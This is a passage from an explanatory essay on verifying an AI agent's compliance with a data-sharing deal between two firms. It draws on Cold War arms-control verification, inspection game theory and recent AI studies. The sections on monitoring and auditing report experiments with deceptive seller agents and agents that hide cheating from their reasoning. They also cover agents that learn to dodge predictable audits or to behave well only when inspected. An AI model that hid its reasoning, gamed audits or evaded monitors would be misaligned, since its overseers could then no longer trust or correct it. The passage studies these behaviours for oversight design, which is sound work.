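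Very little of Baker's counting argument applies to A and B, because it concerns treaties between states about enormous computing projects. B could run its agent on a small share of rented hardware, and a hidden copy of the file needs no specialised chips. A also has no intelligence service to look for undeclared machines. The history of inspections that missed secret sites is more relevant, since A could receive a flawless record from the declared server while B misused the data elsewhere.

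A may do better to create something it can count. It could keep the customer data on its own server and let B's agent query it there. B would need access keys, and because A would issue them, A would know exactly how many existed and could cancel any of them.

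## Monitoring from outside: satellites, telemetry and agents' records

If A keeps the customer data on its own server, it gets its own record of every query B's agent makes, which B can't edit or withhold. States wanted the same kind of evidence, and in the 1970s the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited things that each side could observe without the other's help.

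### What satellites could count

The United States got its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The Corona satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules, and analysts in Washington sometimes waited days to see it. The pictures covered huge areas and showed objects as small as aircraft and tanks. From 1963 a second series, Gambit, took sharper pictures of a few chosen targets, which helped analysts estimate details such as a missile's range. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, by 1968 American analysts felt able to report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they believed Corona would have photographed any.

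Satellite images make it easy to count large objects but much harder to tell what those objects can do. A declassified study released by the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American satellites, gives missile defences as an example. A limit on the number of defence sites is easier to verify than a ban on upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed each country two sites, and a third would have been easy to spot by satellite.

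Some weapons tests also looked like innocent activity. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that carry several warheads. These missiles release several objects in space, as did photographic satellites, which dropped their film in two capsules, or four in a model then under development. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO looked for differences in timing, weight, drag or propulsion that would distinguish the two, and concluded that none was reliable enough to support a verifiable ban. The 1972 agreements did not limit multiple warheads.

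Satellite monitoring worked only as long as the other side allowed it. The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970, in the middle of the negotiations. The 1972 promises not to interfere or conceal helped protect the satellites. Both countries also depended on satellites, so either one could expect to lose its own if it blinded the other's. The agreements didn't define interference or deliberate concealment, and the promises exempted existing construction practices, so neither country had to start building submarines in the open.

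### Missile tests in code

A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to its designers. The United States intercepted Soviet telemetry from ground stations, ships, aircraft and eventually satellites. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) lists what analysts hoped to learn, including the missile's fuel, its accuracy and how much weight it could lift. They had to work out what each number measured, because one signal carried many channels and the Soviet Union didn't supply a key.

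Telemetry was valuable evidence because Soviet engineers needed accurate data to develop their missiles and had little reason to broadcast false data, although they could encrypt what they sent.

This became important under *SALT II* (1979), the next missile treaty, which allowed each country to test one new type of intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them, and a photograph won't reveal a 5% change in it. The treaty let each country encrypt its telemetry except when "such denial impedes verification", but it didn't specify which measurements verification required, so, as Woolf points out, the country doing the testing decided.

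According to *SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985), the rule was vague because both countries wanted to keep the right to encrypt. A more precise rule would also have required the United States to disclose what it could intercept.

The Soviet Union announced one new missile, which the Americans called the SS-24, and then tested another, the SS-25. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The American arms control agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's. *Two Sticking Points of SALT* reports that the Soviet chief of staff replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The Americans did know less about the SS-13, since the Soviet Union had deployed few of them. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers were encrypting much more of their telemetry, including that from SS-25 tests.

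In the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a then-secret directive, President Reagan found that Soviet encryption of missile telemetry deliberately impeded verification and broke Soviet commitments. Moscow said it was complying and asked for more specific charges, which would probably have required Washington to reveal which signals it could read. The two countries had a joint commission for such disputes, but the Soviet Union refused to discuss SALT II there because the United States had never ratified the treaty. Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encryption among the violations he cited.

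The encryption didn't prove that the SS-25 was over the limit, because a country has military reasons to hide even a legal missile's performance. The treaty allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. This was a mistake, because the two sides were bound to disagree about when it did.

The 1991 START treaty fixed this by banning all encryption of missile-test telemetry. Each country also had to give the other tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them. New START had no limit on throw-weight, so telemetry was less necessary and the rules were more permissive. Under its telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a country could encrypt the data from any test unless it planned to share that data. For the tests it did share, it had to broadcast the data unencrypted and explain the format in full, including the number of bits in each word and the position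 of every measurement.

### What A can see of B's agent

A can get four main kinds of evidence about B's agent. The table lists them, starting with the kind B controls least. The last row is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How B could spoil it | What A might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outcomes, such as an offer sent to one of A's invented customers | Whoever receives it | Avoid visible uses of the data | That someone misused the data |
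| Transaction records, such as payments and queries to A's server | A, a bank or a cloud company | Do business through another channel | What B paid and which records it fetched |
| Action logs, such as files opened and programs run | B | Leave out or invent entries | What B did with the data |
| Chain of thought | B or its AI supplier | Withhold it, edit it or train the agent to write it differently | Why the agent did it |

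B has the most control over the evidence that is most informative about the promised use. B's action log could show whether B kept its promise, if A had reason to trust the log.

A can also conclude less from finding no evidence than Corona's analysts could, because its invented customers can't expose every kind of misuse. If one of them does receive an offer, A may have to reveal which customer was invented to prove the breach, the same problem Washington had with the intercepts. A should plant several so that it still has others after revealing one.

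### Reading the seller's reasoning

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a buyer benefits from knowing what the seller is thinking. In its simulation, one AI agent tries to sell another a 2016 Nissan Altima for $12,600. Both know that a standard price guide values the car at $10,990 to $12,540. Only the seller knows that the transmission is failing and may need a $6,000 replacement within three to six months, and it has been instructed not to reveal this.

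A third agent, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, monitors the seller. It reads each of the seller's messages and the reasoning behind it. If a message conceals or contradicts something important the seller knows, the monitor warns the buyer before the buyer's next turn. In one case, the seller noted in its reasoning that the car's shudder was "temporarily masked", but described the car in its message as having no mechanical problems.

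The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition. The table shows the results for a mid-sized buyer (27 billion parameters) facing a much larger seller (235 billion). The walk-away rate includes every negotiation that ended without a deal.

| Condition | Walk-away rate | Deals | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | about 8% | about 92 | none |
| Monitor, seller not told | 41% | 59 | 103 |
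| Monitor, seller told | 56% | 44 | 109 |

In every pair of models that the researchers tested both ways, buyers walked away more often with a monitor than without one, but many still bought the car. Even with the monitor, the smallest buyer model made a deal with the large seller model more than half the time. The walk-away rate was highest when both sides used the large model, but about 13% of those negotiations still ended in a poor deal for the buyer. Warnings averaged roughly one per negotiation in these pairings, so a few of these buyers may never have received one.

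Those who bought after a warning generally paid less than buyers without a monitor, but many still paid well above a fair price, which was roughly $5,000 to $6,500 (the guide price minus the repair). Coffey and colleagues suggest that weaker buyers understood the warning but couldn't turn it into a sensible counter-offer. A could have its agent suspend any deal after a warning, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on the agent's bargaining skill, but A would lose some good deals to false alarms.

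To estimate how many, the researchers checked 60 warnings by hand, 20 for each of three seller models. They judged 50 correct and 10 false. For the two larger sellers, 37 of 40 were correct, but for the smallest only 13 of 20 were, partly because its messages were sometimes incoherent. The researchers didn't check the messages the monitor passed, so the amount of deception it missed is unknown. It could be large, since every seller was told to conceal the fault and had up to five messages to do it.

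Telling the seller about the monitor didn't make it noticeably more honest. The number of warnings barely changed, although some sellers admitted the fault when they couldn't close the sale any other way. Walk-aways rose from 41 to 56, a gap that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but this result comes from a single pair of models. Detection also posed little risk to the seller, because the worst outcome was losing a sale it could make only by hiding the fault.

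The researchers ordered the sellers to conceal information, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would choose to. The order probably also made the concealment easier to detect, because the prompt spelled out the secret and the seller was likely to mention it in its reasoning. The monitor would have much less to find if an agent misled a buyer by leaving something out and never wrote down any reasoning about it.

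### Auditing what the agent did

Action logs can reveal a breach even when the agent's reasons remain unknown. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, studied traces, which are step-by-step logs of an agent's actions, the data it exchanges and its reasoning where available. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit recorded runs of older models, such as GPT-4o, doing office tasks. It checked the runs one action at a time. The final test used 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones.

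Auditing every action takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried a trigger that needs little, a set of fixed rules that chooses which actions the auditor reads. A rule can cover a sequence of events, such as an agent opening sensitive data and then sending something out, which A would want to know about B. The researchers then had a language model improve the rules and the auditor's instructions using mistakes from a separate set of runs. The table measures computation in tokens, the chunks of text that models process.

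| Method | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms among safe runs | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Trigger before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Trigger after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned trigger kept most of the detections, halved the false alarms and used less than a third of the tokens. But the detection figures are somewhat inflated, because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused to let Claude read a harmful trace and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Without the refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% for the tuned trigger and 64.2% for the full audit. The tuned trigger also raised false alarms in 24.2% of the safe runs in another batch, so its low rate in the final test may not carry over to other work.

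Even a false alarm rate of 5.9% is a problem when most agents behave well. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 runs are unsafe. At the rates in the table, the full audit would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 117 safe runs. The tuned trigger would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 58. Most flags would be mistakes with either method, so A should treat a flag as a reason to ask B for an explanation before deciding whether to accuse it of a breach.

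Poor labelling caused some of the misses. The full audit found ten unsafe runs that the tuned trigger missed, and in five of them the trigger had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser. The log identified each button only by a number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. American analysts had the same trouble with unlabelled telemetry channels, and New START's solution would work here too. The contract between A and B should specify what each log entry must contain, including the text on any button the agent clicks.

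Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the traces. That's reasonable when a firm audits its own agents and stores the logs where the agents can't reach them, but not when B keeps the logs and sends them to A. The signed hashes described earlier would expose later changes to the logs, but not an action that B never logged.

A can still use the method on its own agent. In one simulation, an outside agent tried to talk a company's agents into revealing a secret key. The auditor could see the outsider's messages but not its reasoning. It caught all ten attacks when one of the company's agents requested the secret, and it raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs. The test was small, but it suggests that A can catch some of B's tricks by watching how its own agent responds to them.

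### Whether to trust the reasoning text

B has good reasons to withhold its agent's reasoning even if it intends to keep every promise. In the example deal, the agent might write that the data is worth 8 units to B, and A would ask for more than 5 if it read that. The text could also reveal B's instructions or information about its other customers. Some AI companies give their customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so B may not have the original to share. A therefore learns about as little from a refusal as Washington learned about the SS-25 from its encrypted telemetry. A monitor like the one in the car sale is more realistic if a neutral party runs it and passes on only the warnings, though B would still have to trust that party with its secrets.

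If A does get the reasoning text, it has some reason to take it seriously. Like telemetry, reasoning is useful to the side that produces it, because the model uses it to work out its next step. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought, a finding that Coffey and colleagues cite in support of their monitor. An agent that can't easily control its reasoning will have trouble faking innocent reasoning for the monitor.

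But the text may leave out what A is looking for. In the promise games described earlier, agents asked to reason only briefly often didn't mention the promise they broke, while agents asked to write a private plan often included the breach in it. B might therefore make its agent's text less revealing by asking the agent to reason briefly.

B could go further and train the agent to leave evidence of violations out of its reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning on purpose. An agent could do this when it recognises that someone is monitoring it.

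An incriminating passage is therefore much better evidence than a clean one, because an agent rarely has a reason to invent a plan to cheat. A clean passage could come from an honest agent, an agent that said little, or one that B had trained to say nothing. If B also chooses which passages to send, a clean record should hardly change A's mind.

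## Choosing when to inspect: the inspection game

A can choose which of B's records to examine and when, instead of relying on the ones B picks. It can't examine everything, because reading every log is expensive and B won't want another firm going through all its files. So A has to decide how often to check, and B has to decide whether to risk a breach. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector who can make only a few inspections faces a party that may gain by violating its commitments.

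The inspection game comes from arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first studies to roughly 1961 to 1968, when analysts were working out how to verify a nuclear test ban. Any one of many tremors might be an underground test, but inspectors could visit only a few of the sites.

### How often A has to check

Suppose that, compared with complying, B gains *G* from a violation that A misses and loses *L* from one that A catches. If A inspects with probability *p* and an inspection always finds the violation, B's expected gain from violating is

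(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

B has no reason to violate when this is zero or less, which means that

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, A has to inspect at least 20% of the time. The earlier condition for paying the instalments, *p* × *L* > 5, follows the same logic, except that B kept its 5 units there even if A caught it, while *L* here is B's net loss.

Neither side can settle on a fixed action. If A always inspects, B complies, and A spends resources on inspections that find nothing. If A stops inspecting, B starts violating, which gives A a reason to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would change on its own, both sides act at random. A inspects just often enough to leave B indifferent between complying and violating, and B violates just often enough to make inspections worth the resources they use.

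Suppose an inspection costs A 0.3 and catching a violation saves A 3. A is indifferent about inspecting when B violates 10% of the time, because 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. So A inspects 20% of the time and B violates 10%.

Now suppose the penalty rises so that *L* = 9. A 10% chance of inspection is enough to make B indifferent, so A inspects half as often. But B still violates 10% of the time, because that rate depends on A's payoffs, which haven't changed. B now gets away with a violation in 9% of periods, up from 8%.

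### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors also make mistakes, missing some violations and accusing some honest parties. In statistical terms, an inspection is a test of the hypothesis that B complied. A chooses how suspicious the evidence must be before raising an alarm, and lowering that threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because B can then suffer even if it complies. If an honest B faces a false alarm with probability *α*, and each one costs it *F*, B will comply when

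*chance of detection* × (*G* + *L*) ≥ *G* + *α* × *F*

With *G* = 1, *L* = 4 and a 10% false alarm rate, the chance of detection has to be at least 22% if B loses 1 from a false alarm. It has to be at least 28% if A punishes a false alarm as harshly as a real violation.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, lets the inspector choose the false alarm rate. An inspector that can announce its test in advance should choose the lowest rate that still deters violations. A more sensitive test would only add false accusations, since the other side is already complying.

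The full audit and the tuned trigger from the previous section illustrate this. The full audit has a detection rate of 81.5% and a false alarm rate of 11.8%, compared with 72.8% and 5.9% for the trigger. If *G*, *L* and *F* are 1, 4 and 1, A would need to check about 25% of B's runs with the full audit or 28% with the trigger. An honest B would then be falsely accused in 3.0% of its runs with the full audit and 1.6% with the trigger. The less sensitive test is better here because A can make up for the missed violations by checking slightly more often. This assumes that B's agent doesn't learn what the trigger overlooks.

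*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the rule to evidence that arrives in stages. If neither side cares when detection happens, the inspector can collect evidence until the end before raising any alarm. If timing matters, the inspector should compare the average time to an alarm when the inspected party is honest with the average time when it is violating. A would want an early alarm because B can do more with the data each day.

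B also needs some protection against careless accusations. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), an auditor that bears none of the harm from false accusations will drift towards very rare audits with enormous penalties, because this saves on auditing and in theory deters just as well. The contract could make A compensate B for each false accusation.

### Spreading a few inspections over many periods

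Arms inspectors usually had a fixed number of visits, and the other side could count them. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) examined how an inspector should spread such a quota over time, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a solution to a more general version. In the simplest case, the inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods, and the other side intends one violation, worth 1. An inspection finds the violation only if both happen in the same period. The violator then incurs a penalty of *b* and the game ends. The game is zero-sum.

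The solution uses the sum

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *m*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. If both sides play as well as they can, the inspector's expected result is −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*). It should inspect in the first period with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*), then apply the same formula to the periods and inspections that remain.

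With ten periods and two inspections, *s*(10, 2) = *b*² + 10*b* + 45, *s*(9, 1) = *b* + 9 and C(9, 2) = 36.

| Penalty *b* | Inspector's expected result | Chance of inspection in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −36/45 = −0.80 | 9/45 = 20.0% |
| 1 | −36/56 = −0.64 | 10/56 = 17.9% |
| 4 | −36/101 = −0.36 | 13/101 = 12.9% |

A larger penalty again lowers the inspection rate, but this time the inspector is saving its visits for later. Suppose A has one inspection to use over two periods. If A inspects in the first period, B can safely violate in the second. A therefore wants to hold its inspection back, but not so predictably that B violates at once. The formula gives a first-period inspection probability of 1/(*b* + 2), which is one in three when *b* = 1 and one in six when *b* = 4. With a larger penalty, a smaller risk of inspection is enough to deter B in the first period.

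A can follow this plan without knowing whether B has already cheated, which is useful because A usually won't know what happened in the periods it didn't inspect. Von Stengel proved that the inspection probabilities stay the same however many violations the other side intends, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the other side would have gained from it.

Two inspections aren't enough to deter B, though. When *b* = 4, the 12.9% chance of inspection is well below the 20% threshold for a single period. Besides violating now or complying forever, B can wait for the inspections to run out, which is worth 0.36 to it.

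A could do better by replacing the quota with a 20% chance of inspecting in each period, regardless of how often it had inspected before. It would still make two inspections on average, but B would gain nothing by waiting, because the inspections would never run out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify a frequency like this instead of a number. States had reasons to want a firm cap on visits by foreign inspectors, such as New START's 18 a year. A and B may find a rate easier to accept, since checking a log is much less intrusive than visiting a missile base. A would need the capacity for extra inspections, because about 3% of the time it would have to make five or more in ten periods.

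### Announcing a random plan

In the single-period example, B violated 10% of the time. A can reduce this to zero by announcing its inspection rate, if it can also bind itself to that rate. This is called inspector leadership, and the mathematician Michael Maschler introduced it to inspection games in 1966. In von Stengel's version, a "roulette wheel" or similar device determines whether an inspection takes place in each period, with odds that the other side can verify.

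Suppose A commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, so that B strictly prefers to comply. Without the commitment, A would inspect only if it expected to find violations often enough, so some violations would have to occur. The commitment makes A inspect even when it expects none, so B can comply all the time. A's expected loss falls from 0.30 per period, due to B's violations, to about 0.06, due to the inspections.

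Commitment also changes the effect of a harsher penalty. If *L* rises to 9, A can halve its inspections and B will still comply, so A's cost falls to about 0.03. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, found the same pattern in a model of people claiming benefits or loans. When the auditor commits to its audit rates, larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help it, even if claimants respond in the way that is worst for it.

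In the ten-period game with two inspections, A announces the same probabilities as before, and B complies while A has inspections left and violates once they run out. With *b* = 4, B violates with probability 36/101, so B complies throughout the game about 64% of the time. The announcement doesn't change B's expected gain, but A does better because even a caught violation harms A. If a caught violation harms A half as much as a missed one, the announcement cuts A's expected loss from 0.89 to 0.36.

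But B has to believe the announcement. Once B is complying, every inspection looks like a waste of money, and A will be tempted to skip some. An inspector may lose credibility even if it never skips an inspection on purpose. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit at a normal rate or lacks the capacity. After enough periods without an audit, the firm concludes that audits are unlikely, and the inspector may be unable to restore deterrence by trying harder.

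### Proving that the draws are fair

An AI inspector could replace the roulette wheel with a verifiable random function. This function combines an input with a secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the proof. The definition in *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) requires that each input have only one number with a valid proof, so the inspector can't draw again until it gets a number it likes. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) adds the condition that nobody without the secret key can predict the number. A and B could use such a function like this:

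1. Before the contract starts, A publishes its public key and a rule, such as "inspect if the number is in the lowest 21% of its range".
2. Each day, A's agent computes a number from the date and a fresh random value from a public source that neither firm controls.
3. If the number calls for an inspection, A carries one out.
4. At the end of the day, A sends B the number and the proof, and B checks that A followed the rule.

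Without the public random value, A could generate thousands of keys in advance and publish one that gave it very few inspections. The daily proofs would also help with the problem of silence, because if two weeks pass without an inspection, B can see that this was chance and that tomorrow's risk is still 21%. But the proofs cover only the decision to inspect. If A barely reads the records it requests, B might eventually work this out from what A fails to notice.

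A doesn't need a secret key to inspect records that B can no longer change. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a protocol for this called NoCherry. The data holder registers a hash of every record with several independent servers. A network of computers publishes a new random value every three seconds, and a value published after the registration determines which records the holder must reveal. Neither side can influence the choice as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and the network's operators don't collude in large enough numbers to control it.

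NoCherry also has to stop the data holder from retrying until it gets a favorable sample. Suppose that B has 1,000 records, ten of them incriminating, and has to reveal a random tenth. There is a 35% chance that the sample contains none of the ten. If B could secretly register five versions of the same records and present the one with the cleanest sample, that chance would rise to 88%. The protocol therefore allows only one registration under a name that both sides agreed on in advance.

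### Spot checks on the borrowed data

In the data-lending deal, B could log every use of A's customer data and register the day's entries at midnight. The public random value would then determine which tenth of them B shows A in full. If 50 entries recorded misuse, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but if only one did, the chance of including it would be 10%.

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, A needs a 20% chance of catching B. Three bad entries would give A a 27% chance, but two only 19%, so B could profit from one or two bad entries a day. To deter a single bad entry, A would have to raise *L* to 9 or sample more of the log. The contract should also limit how much one entry can cover. Otherwise B's agent could copy the entire customer file with a single query, which would leave only one bad entry in the log.

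A could also inspect B's safeguards, such as its access restrictions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any safeguard it inspects. The auditor then has a 32% chance of catching any given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The three-year figure applies only to faults that persist, such as a broken access restriction, not to a single act of copying.

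To check whether B trained a model on the data for some other purpose, A could use the method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026). It divides a training run into blocks and lets a client verify a random selection of them, so the company doing the training can't predict which ones the client will check.

None of this can check data outside the records. Karamuk and colleagues point out that a sample of the registered records can't show that the holder registered everything. A would still need to keep the data on its own server to get a complete record of B's queries.

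### How AI agents respond to audits

The threshold formula assumes that B weighs its gain against the expected penalty, but language models often don't. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, twelve models acted as purchasing agents under a rule that required certified suppliers, which cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. In one version, the prompt described an audit as unlikely and set the fine at $2,400, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Nine of the twelve models still followed the rule in at least 84% of trials when it was firmly worded, and five always did.

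Models also broke the rule when complying was cheaper. When the prompt called certification optional but described an audit as likely, with a fine of $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time. A would therefore have to test B's model to find out what deters it, and B could switch models after the test.

Training under audits might make agents behave more as the theory predicts, since training reinforces whatever earns the most reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models using a flawed scoring system that overvalued some kinds of answer. They audited a random share of the answers, replacing the flawed score with a more accurate one and subtracting a fine if the flawed score had been much too high. They then varied the audit rate, adjusting the fine so that the product of the two stayed constant. Simple deterrence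 theory predicts that this will make no difference.

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the trained models' win rate with AI judges by about 4 percentage points, while rare, severe audits were barely better than none. The experiment's design probably explains part of this, because each audit also gave the model a more accurate score to learn from. Still, the result gives A reason to be wary of relying on a huge penalty that it almost never applies.

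Wang and colleagues also tried a predictable rule, auditing any answer whose score exceeded a second system's score by more than a fixed amount. During training, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the cutoff, which suggests that a model can learn to avoid audits it can predict. Random audits worked as well as the same number of targeted audits.

The auditor may also be an AI model, and its incentives can weaken as the other model improves. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to write programs and another to find bugs in them. In their version of the inspection game, a larger penalty for bad answers lowers the equilibrium audit rate, as in the example with A and B. They therefore changed both models' rewards during training, choosing among eight reward schemes based on recent results. The share of attempts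 in which the first model submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% under fixed rewards.

This was a single training run with a small model, and part of the improvement involved a tradeoff. On a separate set of programming problems, the model declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems overall than one trained with a simple fixed reward.

Auditors can also save effort by checking less often by default and more often after something suspicious happens. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models audits of companies that run AI models for customers and put up a security deposit. In one calculation, responding to suspicious signals let the auditor reduce its baseline audit rate from 37% to 14.5%, and a stronger response reduced it to zero.

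A shouldn't audit only when B's agent looks suspicious, because B would then face no audits as long as its agent avoided looking that way. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining triggered audits with random ones, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### When random checks don't deter

Random checks deter B only if it can't tell when one is coming. Avenhaus calculated that ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and in the 1990s they were checking at about that rate. According to his model, the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half. Avenhaus thought one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before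 they could check anyone's ticket. An AI agent that can recognise inspections could likewise comply only during inspections, whatever the announced rate.

B also has to lose something when A catches it. If *L* is zero, the threshold is 100%, so A would have to inspect all the time. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, deals with this by having agents post deposits whose size depends on the chance of detection. Its pessimistic estimate of that chance for one kind of check is 33%, and the threshold formula then requires a net loss of about twice the gain. Someone also has to be able to take the deposit, which may be harder than calculating its size.

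Finally, no single violation can be worth so much that B stops caring about the penalty. If B could gain 96 by selling the whole customer file and lose only 4 if A caught it, A would have to inspect 96% of the time. Von Stengel gives the example of a series of nuclear material thefts, in which the last is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. His inspection plan still works if the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, but it's hard to see who could impose such a penalty on a state that has just built a bomb, or on a firm that has sold the file and shut down.

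A can't do much about the size of the penalty in a case like that, but it can limit what B gains from one violation. If A's server releases only a few hundred records a day, B has to cheat many times to get the whole file, and it risks an inspection each time.

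## Inspection and secrets: proving compliance without giving too much away

B's logs, like its agent's reasoning, contain business secrets, so B might refuse an inspection even if it has kept every promise.

States have refused inspections on similar grounds, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, can't by itself explain why agreements are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

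### How much monitoring a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something of value between them in each period. One of them (call it the host) might secretly arm. The other, the monitor, can respond by attacking or by arming too, which is costly for both. In a deal, the host promises not to arm and the monitor gives it a better share. If the monitor watches only from outside, with satellites and spies, a deal is possible exactly when

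δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now |
| λ | chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapons |
| τ | chance that the monitor detects a period of work that has not succeeded |
| S | what the two states together gain from having a deal |
| k | cost to the host of one period of work |
| W | the host's payoff once it has the weapons |
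| V | the host's payoff if the deal collapses before it has them |

The left side is the most the host can lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. The monitor can offer the host a reward of at most S for complying, which the monitor withdraws if the weapons appear or if it detects the unfinished work.

Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 2 and W − V = 8. The temptation is then −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.71, and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. The host complies if τ is at least 0.52/1.71, or about 0.30. The monitor can miss 70% of the illegal work in any one period because the work usually takes many periods, and each period gives the monitor another chance to detect it. If λ doubles to 0.2, the required detection rate rises to about 0.72. This is a problem for A because B can copy a file in seconds.

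### How much access is too much

Inspectors can raise τ, but they may also learn where the host's defences are weak. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here M is what the monitor would get by attacking or out-arming the host while the host is open to inspection. The right side is everything the two states have to divide, which comes to 20 when δ = 0.95. The left side is the sum of what the monitor could get by exploiting its access and what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. (The 1 is the current period's value, which the two states have already divided by then.) If the total is more than 20, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

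The first condition still applies, with the higher τ from inspections. S and V also change, because a conflict might now begin while the host is exposed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W is 12, V is 4, and the monitor's conflict payoff is 14 without inspections. The second condition then allows M to rise to about 15.25. Satellites alone detect 10% of illegal work per period, which is too little for a deal. Inspections detect more, but they raise the monitor's conflict payoff and lower the host's by the same amount.

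| | Inspections reveal little else | Inspections reveal a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's gain per 10 extra points of detection | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Detection needed to deter the host | 33% | 47% |
| Most detection the host can safely allow | 73% | 26% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes, between 33% and 73% | No |

In the right-hand column, any access that would deter the host would also tempt the monitor to exploit it. In both columns, deterring the host requires a chance of detection above 30%, because an exposed host has more to gain from arming.

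If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some level of access would always be enough to make an agreement work, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a host that cheated would be no better off militarily than if it had never signed, because its rival would see it arming and respond as it would have without an agreement.

The model also suggests that refusing inspection is poor evidence of cheating. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, the host keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming. It does so only to protect its chances in a conflict.

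### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his own life. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

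American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The lack of direct evidence didn't reassure them, because Iraq had successfully concealed programmes before. The United States invaded in 2003, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons.

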